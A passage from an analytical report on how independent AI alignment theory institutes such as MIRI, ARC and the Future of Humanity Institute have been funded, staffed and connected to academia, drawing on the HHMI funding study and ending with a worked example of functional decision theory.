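ARC can spend years on tiny networks only if somebody keeps paying its researchers while they have little to show. The best evidence that patient funding improves research comes from biomedicine, where two large American funders offer very different terms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, typically pays for one specified project for about three years, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, chooses people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years, lets them change direction, and pays for two more years if it does not renew their appointments.

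In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. It worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that if he hadn't succeeded in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

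### The Howard Hughes study

One lucky success doesn't show that better funding terms produce better science. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

The HHMI investigators were already ahead when they were appointed. On average they had published 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, against 3.7 for the prizewinners. A simple comparison would therefore give HHMI credit for talent that it had only spotted. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability $p$ of appointment from their publications, NIH funding, field and other characteristics. They then gave each prizewinner a weight proportional to

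$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose HHMI appoints 50 of 100 scientists with strong records and 10 of 100 with weaker ones. The 50 strong scientists it passes over get a weight of 1 each, and the 90 weaker ones get 1/9 each. They then count as 50 and 10 scientists, which gives the comparison group the same mix of records as the investigators. Azoulay and colleagues left out 49 scientists who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that lasting differences between individuals would cancel out.

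On this estimate, appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The two groups' output was similar at first and diverged only after four or five years.

The investigators also published about 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but it is weak evidence because the investigators published more papers of every kind, so the share that flopped rose little if at all. The subjects of the papers are better evidence. The investigators worked on newer topics than the prizewinners, and the keywords of their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier ones.

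HHMI's patience was limited. An investigator's first-term output had no measurable effect on whether HHMI renewed the appointment, but second-term output did. HHMI dropped about 15% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second.

The study isn't an experiment, so its results may partly reflect HHMI's judges being good at recognising people who were about to try something new. No weighting by past record would remove that effect. HHMI also gave its investigators a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. HHMI provided patience, money, freedom and expert criticism together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

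The result is even harder to apply to an institute. HHMI's investigators stayed at their universities, so those who lost their appointments usually still had a job, students and colleagues. If a small institute's only funder withdraws, everyone there may be out of work. HHMI also chose which individuals to protect, whereas a donor to an institute normally leaves that choice to the directors.

### Endowments, patrons, grants and small donors

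An endowment gives an institute the most time. The Institute for Advanced Study could let its professors work on anything for as long as they liked. But an institute that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need about $41 million to cover the $1.65 million that MIRI spent in 2015, and $175 million to cover a $7 million budget. An endowment protects the institute but not any particular project. The Institute for Advanced Study gave up its computer even though it was in no danger of running out of money.

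A single patron can start a group with much less money and can be just as patient. Alfred Cowles paid for ten years of thin results. But the funding lasts only as long as the patron's interest or fortune does. The Martin Company's goals changed after nine years, and the RIAS mathematicians left. Jeff Hawkins's institute joined Berkeley after three years.

Renewable grants can pay for a larger staff than most patrons would, but the institute has to persuade its funder again every two or three years. In 2016 Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to renew its support for MIRI in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. HHMI's investigators would also have had little to show after two or three years.

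With many small donors, no one person can close an institute or tell it what to study. But the institute has trouble planning around their donations, and can hardly promise a theorist five years' salary. MIRI raised $589,248 from 251 donors in its autumn 2016 fundraiser, $160,000 less than it wanted, and its hiring plans for the next two years depended heavily on what it received in December and January. In December 2025, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million to its first fundraiser in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 71% of this came on or after Christmas Day.

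### MIRI's money

MIRI did its best-known work on a small and unreliable income. Its *2015 in review* (2016) reports contributions of $1.58 million, including a one-off anonymous gift of $219,000. The investor Peter Thiel, an earlier supporter, had stopped giving. MIRI still doubled its research team from three to six. The last to join was Scott Garrabrant, who arrived in December and discovered logical induction soon afterwards.

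Much larger sums followed:

| Year | Money | Research at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Spending of $1.65 million, income of about $1.6 million | The team grew from three to six |
| 2016 | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy | Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction |
| 2017 | $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy, over three years | Most effort moved from theory to new projects |
| 2019 | $2.65 million from Open Philanthropy, over two years | Theory continued on a smaller scale |
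| 2020 | $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, over two years | MIRI's leaders decided that the new projects had largely failed |
| 2021 | $20 million from two cryptocurrency donors | MIRI was scaling back its research |
| 2024 | $15.2 million in net assets at the end of the year | The theory team left |

The 2019 figure comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The 2021 donors were Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave $4.4 million, and an anonymous investor who gave $15.6 million. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) explains that the investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

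These terms were about as close to HHMI's as an independent institute is likely to get. MIRI had guaranteed income for five years, and the donor attached no conditions about results. But the guarantee was to MIRI, and its leaders used their freedom to spend the money on something other than theory. The theorists had no more security than before.

MIRI (2024) reports that it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. MIRI's *Financial Statements* give $15.2 million in net assets, of which $6.1 million was locked until January 2025. MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024, so the audited figure would also cover a little over two years at that rate.

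MIRI let its theorists go in a year when it could have paid them, so lack of money did not end the theory programme. A MIRI employee has said that when budgeting, the institute decides whether something is worth doing and then finds the resources, which fits the reasons its leaders gave at the time.

Money may still have had some influence. MIRI received only about $0.6 million in contributions and grants in 2024 and was relying mostly on savings, so each extra year of theory would have left less for its new campaign against AI development. Its total research spending fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while its outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. At the end of 2025, MIRI still held $193,000 that donors had reserved for an "Eisenstat Research Program", apparently for the work of Sam Eisenstat, who proposed the theory of condensation.

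### Did the money come too late?

Defenders of MIRI's theory programme can reply that it was short of money when its ideas were new and well funded only after its leaders had lost hope. The dates partly support this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant, just as logical induction opened up work for more researchers at MIRI. The $20 million arrived in spring 2021, a few months after MIRI announced that it was scaling back.

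The years in between count against this explanation. The 2017 grant was worth $1.25 million a year, not much less than the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had turned down a year earlier. MIRI could have hired more theorists with it, but by then its leaders preferred other projects. In 2016, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had also told Open Philanthropy that two years of reserves and $3–4 million a year would be enough for MIRI to employ nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, and for him to stop fundraising. He would put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems. Even after adjusting for inflation, MIRI spent more than that annual budget in every year from 2019 to 2023.

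So a shortage of money probably kept the theory team small until 2017. A larger team might have found uses for logical induction before MIRI's leaders turned to other work. After 2017, the team's size depended mainly on what those leaders wanted.

### Too few independent judges

HHMI's patient funding came with demanding criticism. At each review, investigators submitted their five best papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists whom HHMI did not support. The investigators also met every year to criticise one another's research. According to the economic theory behind the study, people who don't get such feedback waste more time on ideas that won't work.

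MIRI's theorists had much less of this. The 2016 review was thorough, but the 2017 increase depended largely on one enthusiastic reader. When Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, it said it saw the pros and cons much as before. A "committee for effective altruism support" set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy mentioned no new technical review, although this was its largest grant to MIRI.

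Adding reviewers would not necessarily have improved the decisions. MIRI (2016) pointed out that two of the papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. The NIH's reviewers were just as wrong about Capecchi's third project. Experts often can't tell which early steps will lead to important results, which is an argument for letting researchers continue for a few years whatever the experts think.

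This argument is much weaker once there is a finished result to examine. Capecchi's experiments had convinced the NIH by 1984, and its reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored their advice. Logical induction was ready for similar review by late 2016. A panel of logicians, economists and machine learning researchers who met the team every year could have told MIRI's leaders which parts other people might use, or that they were giving up too soon. MIRI made such review harder by keeping most of its newer work private.

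### Who pays for alignment theory now?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is still the largest charitable funder in the field. Longterm Wiki (2026), citing an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts Coefficient Giving's recorded grants for technical AI safety in 2024 at $28 million. Of this, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what existing models do. That left at most about $9 million for theory, and probably far less, because the remainder also covered all other technical work. A 2025 call for proposals offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki, an average of slightly under $2 million per area. These figures are incomplete because Coefficient Giving does not publish all its grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

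A single recent grant is larger than both of these sums together. Timaeus, one of the small theory groups that ARIA lists, began in 2023 with $143,000 from four people who were giving away money on behalf of the charity Manifund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which then received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. There is no public breakdown of how much of this will pay for theory. Timaeus could start because a few people were able to approve a small grant quickly, and a large funder came in once there was work to judge. Manifund presents this as a success for its own programme and says less about early grants that led nowhere.

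The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered in 2025 to match up to $1.6 million in donations to MIRI. By then MIRI was mostly campaigning, so little of this money could have gone to theory.

Governments are a newer source of funding. UK AISI's Alignment Project opened in 2025 with about £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities. One of its partners, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026), has committed $1 million. The projects it describes include a statistical theory, at the University of Alberta, of whether retraining can reliably remove bad behaviour from a model. Another, at the University of Toronto, uses simulated particle physics data to study how models learn, because theorists often rely on unrealistically simple data. Both are at universities, which can add a grant to salaries and students they already have.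 A small institute applying for the same money has to cover all its costs.

The largest potential source of funding is the wealth that AI companies have created. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money depended on the companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, so its employees can more easily turn shares into donations. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to theory. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does mostly experimental work, already has a $36 million grant, more than twice what MIRI had at the end of 2024.

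### When funders think alike

Most of the charitable money for alignment theory has come from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. By July 2022, MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $0.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $0.67 million from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2020, Open Philanthropy expected to cover about 60% of MIRI's budget (MIRI 2020).

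Sympathetic funders made the theory possible. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI in 2016 despite doubts about its research, partly because conventional funders were unlikely to. It also cited MIRI's closeness to its own values. An ordinary science agency would have turned MIRI down after the reviews its research received.

Funders who share advisers and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an institute has three funders, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing within two years. The chance of losing all three is 0.1% if they decide independently, but 10% if they would all withdraw for the same reason. If one funder dislikes a theorist's approach, its objections may also reach the other two before the theorist applies to them.

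MIRI's cryptocurrency donors made it somewhat less dependent on Open Philanthropy. In 2021 two of them gave more than Open Philanthropy had given in total, and MIRI could change its strategy without first seeking Open Philanthropy's approval. Its donors didn't insist on theory either. In the winter of 2025–26, long after the theory team had gone, MIRI raised $16.3 million, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures.

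Much of the newer donors' wealth depends on the value of AI companies, so these donors are less independent of one another than they look. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to such a loss, along with the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Another respondent suggested that the loss might not matter much, since a crash would probably slow AI progress and make the need for money less urgent. That may be true for work on next year's models, but theory that needs decades would have its best chance if progress slowed, and the same crash could leave the institutes working on it without funding.

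## Who can small institutes recruit, and who trains them?

A university department can train the people it later hires. Its doctoral students accept low pay for five or six years because they get regular supervision and a degree that other employers recognise. An independent institute usually cannot offer a degree. It must either hire people a university has already trained or train newcomers itself.

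### Established scholars, visitors or beginners

Established scholars give an institute the fastest start because they can begin work at once and supervise others. They also have enough reputation to disagree with the director. But they are hard to recruit. Solomon Lefschetz came out of retirement to join RIAS, so he had no post to give up, but Abraham Wald would not consider the Cowles Commission without a faculty position.

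Researchers can visit a small institute without risking their careers because they keep their university jobs. The Santa Fe Institute gets most of its scientists this way. Visitors are free to say what they think, and they bring the institute's ideas back to their universities. But if a visitor stays three months and needs two to understand a problem, there is little time left to solve it.

Beginners are the cheapest to hire but need the most supervision. They learn much of the subject from their employers, so they may be slow to notice when their employers are wrong. Many will also leave, and few employers want a young alignment theorist whom an institute has let go, whereas universities were eager to hire the young scientists who left the Rockefeller Institute.

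### How MIRI chose its researchers

MIRI mostly hired people without established research careers. For its theory programme, it wanted unusual mathematicians. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) recalled that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste, roughly a shared sense of which questions matter and what would count as progress. MIRI relaxed this requirement for the programming projects it had begun in 2017, because their next steps were easier to see. Soares now wanted people as capable as a high-end Google programmer, and said they didn't need a doctorate, machine learning background or research experience.

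MIRI met many of its recruits at four- or five-day workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. A summer programme aimed more at mathematicians received over 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017 (MIRI, 2018). Six interns also spent ten weeks at MIRI that year. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 for grants to let strong candidates take three to six months off work to retrain, and MIRI had awarded two by September.

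By the end of 2019, MIRI had added eight researchers in two years and expected its research team to reach 20. MIRI (2019) introduces four of the newest: two software engineers, a student about to finish a mathematics degree, and an independent researcher who had studied physics and philosophy. One of the engineers, Evan Hubinger, had already co-written an influential paper on how trained systems might acquire goals of their own. None of the four was an established academic who could have trained the others.

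MIRI also had what it called a "pretty flat management structure", and its mathematical researchers largely followed their own taste. An experienced researcher may do well with that much freedom, but a beginner needs someone to point out when a problem is too hard or the answer is already in a textbook.

Soares acknowledged that keeping research private would make it harder to attract and judge new people, because MIRI would have fewer chances to work with them before hiring. Recruits also took a risk, since they might leave after several years with little published work to show another employer.

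### Where was anyone supposed to learn?

In 2022, MIRI's recommended path to a research fellowship included attending a workshop, going to several meetings of a local discussion group and posting original ideas on a forum. Critics in *Have You Tried Hiring People?* objected that people with valuable skills don't do unpaid work before an interview. One could find no research workshop listed after 2018, and added that the discussion group nearest to Terence Tao, a Fields medallist in Los Angeles, was six hours away by car.

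Individual applicants had complaints too. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a rejected candidate describes an awkward last evening when the recruiter talked about how hard it was to find interesting people while the candidate was still waiting for an answer. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, another applicant recalls that MIRI promised to get in touch when the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did.

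Other critics asked how people were supposed to become good enough for MIRI. The existing groups were small and selective, and people often had to study unpaid before they could win a grant to study full time. One reader replied that competent people interested in alignment could easily get such grants. Even if that is true, a grant that pays for a year of reading doesn't provide anyone to correct the recipient's mistakes.

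The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended MIRI in the same discussion as Tao's admirer. He argued that money can't simply buy alignment research, because the few people able to judge the work would have to spend much of their time checking it. This shortage of experienced people's time also limits supervision. His second argument was about a shortage of talent. He guessed that the best researchers are many times more productive than people only slightly below them.

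### ARC's visitors

ARC has relied more on universities to train its staff. Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley, and Jacob Hilton has one in set theory from Leeds. Michael Winer was a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study.

In 2023 ARC advertised for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Its research had reached concrete mathematical problems, so newcomers could contribute without first learning a whole philosophy of AI. Candidates took a three-hour test, had a short phone call and spent a day at the office. Most of those accepted could expect to visit for one to three months, and ARC planned to invite about half of these visitors to stay. Researchers worked on problems independently but met with an adviser often, for example twice a week.

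ARC still hires mainly through visits, which now typically last ten weeks and can start at any time of year. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's account of his visit. He received small projects suited to his training in statistical physics, and he thought ARC was run much like a university computer science lab.

This system has produced few permanent staff. In 2023 ARC had three permanent researchers and up to three temporary ones. It paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume later that year. Its current staff list has five full-time researchers. If ARC had hosted just one visitor at a time, for ten weeks each, it could have tried out five people a year. If half of them had stayed, it would have gained seven or eight researchers in three years. The hiring pause and departures explain some of the difference. Mark Xu, one of the three permanent researchers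 in 2023, is no longer on the list, and David Matolcsi has also left.

ARC's leaders have also moved between nonprofits, companies and government. Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Christiano led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, founded ARC, and later became technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since returning to ARC, he has kept advising the government part-time. He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and the committee that oversees the company's safety and security. The foundation says that in his government role he takes no part in any OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

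These posts give ARC a good view of how companies build and test AI. They also take up the time of its most experienced researcher, which matters a lot in a group of five. An outsider might wonder how freely ARC could criticise a company whose safety its director helps oversee.

### Training in twelve weeks

Several programmes now offer some of the training that the institutes lacked. The largest, MATS, pairs researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and lets them apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme became almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

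ARC supervises some MATS fellows, each of whom has a mentor and usually works on several projects. It asks for the mathematics of a strong undergraduate at a leading university and the ability to make progress without a formal problem statement, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. Undergraduate courses teach the first much better than the second, since they mostly set problems that are already stated precisely.

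Other programmes focus more on theory or on people from other sciences. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, brings researchers from fields such as physics and biology into AI safety. Iliad organises conferences and courses on the mathematics of alignment. Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, planned two to five meetings a week for its 2026 fellows because explaining the research problems takes a long time. It warned that big results seem to take more than ten weeks, but asked all fellows to write something up at the end.

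Twelve weeks with a good mentor may be enough for a physicist with a doctorate to switch fields, but it is a small part of the training a new graduate would get from a doctorate. Even the longest MATS extension brings the total to only about 15 months.

The number of fellows is a poor guide to the number of new theorists, because MATS also covers security, governance and experimental work. MIRI's *Careers* page now invites MATS applicants to work on governance. A programme could place nearly all its fellows in AI safety jobs without adding anyone to the theory groups. A better measure would be how many fellows who began in theory were still doing it three years later, and where they were working.

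### What the companies can offer

In 2023, ARC advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year for most researchers. *Research scientist and research engineer roles* lists Timaeus's pay for posts in early 2026 as $50 to $100 an hour, or roughly $104,000 to $208,000 for a full year. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a job for an automation lead in Berkeley, apparently at ARC, at $200,000 to $600,000.

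These salaries are far above university stipends. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. If the stipend is $40,000 to $50,000, the median salary is $200,000 to $250,000, which is within ARC's range. ARC and the companies differ more in equity, because company employees also receive shares, which can be worth much more than their salaries. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that even Resolution, the best-funded new nonprofit, pays less than the companies' equity packages, though more than nonprofits and universities usually do.

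Limited computing power is a smaller disadvantage for theorists than for experimenters. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, but ARC's main experiments used small networks. The disadvantage grows if an institute wants to use AI systems as research staff.

Companies also attract people who care about safety. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in 2026 and decided to join OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. The podcast TOE describes his move to OpenAI's safety team as temporary.

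He isn't the only one leaving. A mathematician writes in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) that senior colleagues are joining AI companies as AI begins to prove important theorems, and that some of them haven't considered the dangers. Other mathematicians no longer know what to do with their careers. Cowles gained from a similar upheaval when able émigrés arrived in America with few prospects, but today's mathematicians have much better offers.

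One reader of that post suggested pointing them to ARC. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper on logical induction, doubted that newcomers could be directed to the parts of alignment that matter, because those parts involve vague questions that few people are willing to work on for years. Two others with similar doubts thought many problems in agent foundations were too hard or too poorly defined. ARC can direct newcomers more easily because a mathematician can test whether an algorithm beats sampling without first agreeing with ARC about anything else.

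Resolution is trying to attract such people with senior colleagues and a $160 million grant. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus had founded it as Sequent. Its leaders include Geoffrey Irving, who did early work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. When it started, Sequent argued that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on its success in hiring and its computing needs.

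### Too few able people, or too few supervisors?

Applications to MIRI's summer programme more than tripled in a year and those to MATS rose twentyfold, yet ARC grew by only two permanent researchers between 2023 and 2026. This suggests that the main problem was the institutes' inability to absorb applicants rather than a lack of able people. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had pointed to the same weakness in 2016, when they compared MIRI's output to that of an unsupervised graduate student.

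Many applicants may have lacked the ability to turn a vague worry into a precise question, which ARC requires and examinations rarely measure. MIRI's best result, logical induction, came from someone who needed little guidance from the institute. Scott Garrabrant discovered it soon after arriving, but he had already completed a doctorate in mathematics under a university's supervision.

We can't settle the question by looking at MIRI's later recruits, because most of them worked on private programming projects. If those projects failed because the ideas behind them were wrong, better supervision would not have made the projects succeed.

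The two shortages also worsen each other, because a good supervisor is an able researcher with years of experience. If each supervisor can train three beginners at a time, training takes three years, and one beginner in three becomes a supervisor, the number of supervisors doubles every three years, and five become 40 after nine years. If companies hire away half of the new supervisors, the five become only about 17. Twelve-week courses don't change this much unless somebody continues the training afterwards.

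A lack of supervision seems the better explanation for MIRI, which gave inexperienced people a lot of freedom and few senior colleagues. ARC supervises its researchers more closely, and it is harder to tell whether it has stayed small because it lacks supervisors or because it lacks suitable candidates. Resolution may provide some evidence, because it has experienced theorists and enough money to hire many people for them to supervise.

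### A group of like minds

Soares argued that a small group was an advantage because new concepts regularly come from small communities whose members don't have to keep restating half-formed ideas in other people's terms. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to worry that an idea might help someone build dangerous AI.

His main example was the physicist Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations. But Maxwell could build on Faraday's work because Faraday had published it. The example supports letting people develop strange ideas in peace, and also publishing those ideas so that others can build on them.

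Close groups also tend to recruit people who already agree with them. Alex Altair of Dovetail told Transformer that hiring someone he knows is much easier, because he has to vet strangers from scratch. Many AI safety researchers and funders share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, warned that they may mistake groupthink for truth.

Hiring for a close fit on research taste is particularly risky because it excludes anyone who thinks the institute is working on the wrong problem. MIRI's researchers still disagreed about methods. Abram Demski, for example, turned from classical decision theory towards learning theory around the end of 2018. ARC supported Matolcsi when he published his objections to its whole plan, but he had already left.

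A larger organisation may find it easier to keep people who disagree with some of its work. When an agent foundations team joined Resolution, its members wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they did not want joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else there. They worried that research on automation could speed up AI in general.

ARC's researchers share a building with 15 to 20 other organisations, so they have plenty of people to talk to at lunch, but most of those people also work on AI safety. Oswald Avery, by contrast, ate lunch at an institute that was the main centre of the view his discovery contradicted. A small alignment institute can't afford to employ many of its critics, but it could invite them to visit for ten weeks.

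## Do ties to an established discipline make theory last?

An institute that invites its critics for ten weeks gets a small part of what an established discipline provides all year. A discipline's referees read a paper because an editor asked them to, and they don't have to please its authors. The discipline also has earlier results and people who know where to look for them. Its students need thesis topics, and its researchers may use a new theorem for purposes its authors never considered.

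Alignment researchers often work without ties to an established discipline. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that those outside academia tend to give three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. The first is the most worrying, because the people who end up using a theory have often never met its authors. Transformer also reports that specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues.

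Belonging to a discipline also has drawbacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviewing is unpaid, and so many overworked reviewers now pass papers to chatbots that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. Delay matters less for theory than for tests of the latest model, because a correct theorem will still be correct in three months. The pressure to work on accepted problems probably matters more. According to Krueger, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until recently, so a young researcher who chose it was taking a risk.

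### The Future of Humanity Institute

An institute inside a university also has to deal with the university's administration. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did so at Oxford for almost 19 years. In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the university over £70 million, and a small part of the money allowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom to set up FHI within the Faculty of Philosophy. Its researchers studied dangers to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. They had no teaching duties and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals.

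FHI produced concepts more often than theorems, though some of the concepts have simple mathematics behind them. One is the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten laboratories each have a dangerous result that they ought to keep secret, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%,$$

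although each laboratory is right 90% of the time. Each should therefore be more cautious than its own judgement suggests.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how FHI's relations with Oxford broke down. The university stopped FHI from hiring in late 2020 and later froze its fundraising. FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account, and they jokingly called that amount of work "the Oxford". Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the first wave of COVID-19, was offered money to extend it to the whole world. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

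FHI was partly to blame. A former member of staff wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and the faculty once had to keep paying for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he criticized him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for some months while it investigated an offensive email about race he had written in 1996. It concluded that he did not hold racist views. During the suspension, staff could not get answers about their future because the university would discuss it only with the director. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the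 email had nothing to do with the decision.

FHI's closure shows how belonging to a university can harm an institute, but it is weaker evidence about the value of belonging to a discipline, because FHI hardly belonged to one. Ough reports that FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Chicago's economists had fought with the Cowles Commission too, but they came to its seminars and argued about its models. Oxford's philosophers had little reason to referee or use most of what FHI produced, so the tie harmed FHI without giving it the benefit of much criticism. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar body whose work looked more like ordinary academic research, outlasted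 FHI in the same faculty.

FHI's ideas have outlasted the institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI began there, and former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Some of that influence probably came from Oxford's name, which FHI's staff were reluctant to give up. They discussed becoming an independent body, joining one of the colleges or moving to the physics department, but none of these plans worked out.

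### MIRI stops publishing most of its results

MIRI was independent of any university, and in 2018 it also gave up most of its contact with outside researchers. It decided to keep its results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Nate Soares gave the reasons in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). He wrote that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining half-formed ideas to a wide audience took time away from research. He also thought the audience would gain little, since machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction or functional decision theory" and weren't meant to.

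Soares also feared that a better theory of alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 2 and 3 might be given as "between 1.41 and 1.74". This makes calculations safer but no faster, and he thought anyone who discovered the alignment equivalent should publish it at once. Researchers relied on probability theory, however, to discover modern machine learning, even though one can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea one would find. Under the new policy, researchers could have the idea first and worry about its consequences later.

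Soares expected substantial drawbacks. Besides the difficulty with recruiting, MIRI would find it harder to raise money, help other researchers and get useful criticism from them. He thought MIRI would probably face most of these drawbacks in full, but still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

Two years later MIRI's leaders judged that the main projects had largely failed. That outcome doesn't support the argument for secrecy, but it doesn't refute it either, since nobody can say whether the projects would have gone better in public. Secrecy did make the failure less useful, because other researchers could not see what MIRI had tried or salvage any part of it.

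The fear of speeding up AI was reasonable for some kinds of work, though it is less convincing for results as remote from practice as Soares said MIRI's were. He would answer that remote ideas can become practical ten years later, and give probability theory as an example. But an institute that withholds ideas because of what they might one day lead to will also withhold the ones that other people could have developed into a working theory of alignment. MIRI could have reduced this loss by showing private results to a few outside specialists who promised to keep them confidential.

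### Functional decision theory and the philosophers

MIRI sent its work on decision theory to philosophers, who had been studying the same problems for decades. In the transparent-box version of one standard problem, the left box holds $1,000 and the right box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the right one. Someone very good at predicting people put the $1 million there only if they expected you to leave the $1,000.

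Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. People who take only the right-hand box get an average of $990,000, because they find it full 99% of the time. People who take both get

$$0.99\times\$1{,}000+0.01\times\$1{,}001{,}000=\$11{,}000.$$

But the boxes are already in front of you, and whatever is in them, you will get $1,000 more by taking both. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, only what your action can bring about matters, so the rational choice is to take both.

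*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a different rule. The predictor has in effect worked out what your method of deciding will produce, so you should choose as though you were setting that method's output everywhere it is used, including in the predictor's reasoning. You then take only one box. By the same reasoning, you should refuse to pay a blackmailer, because blackmailers seldom target people they know will refuse.

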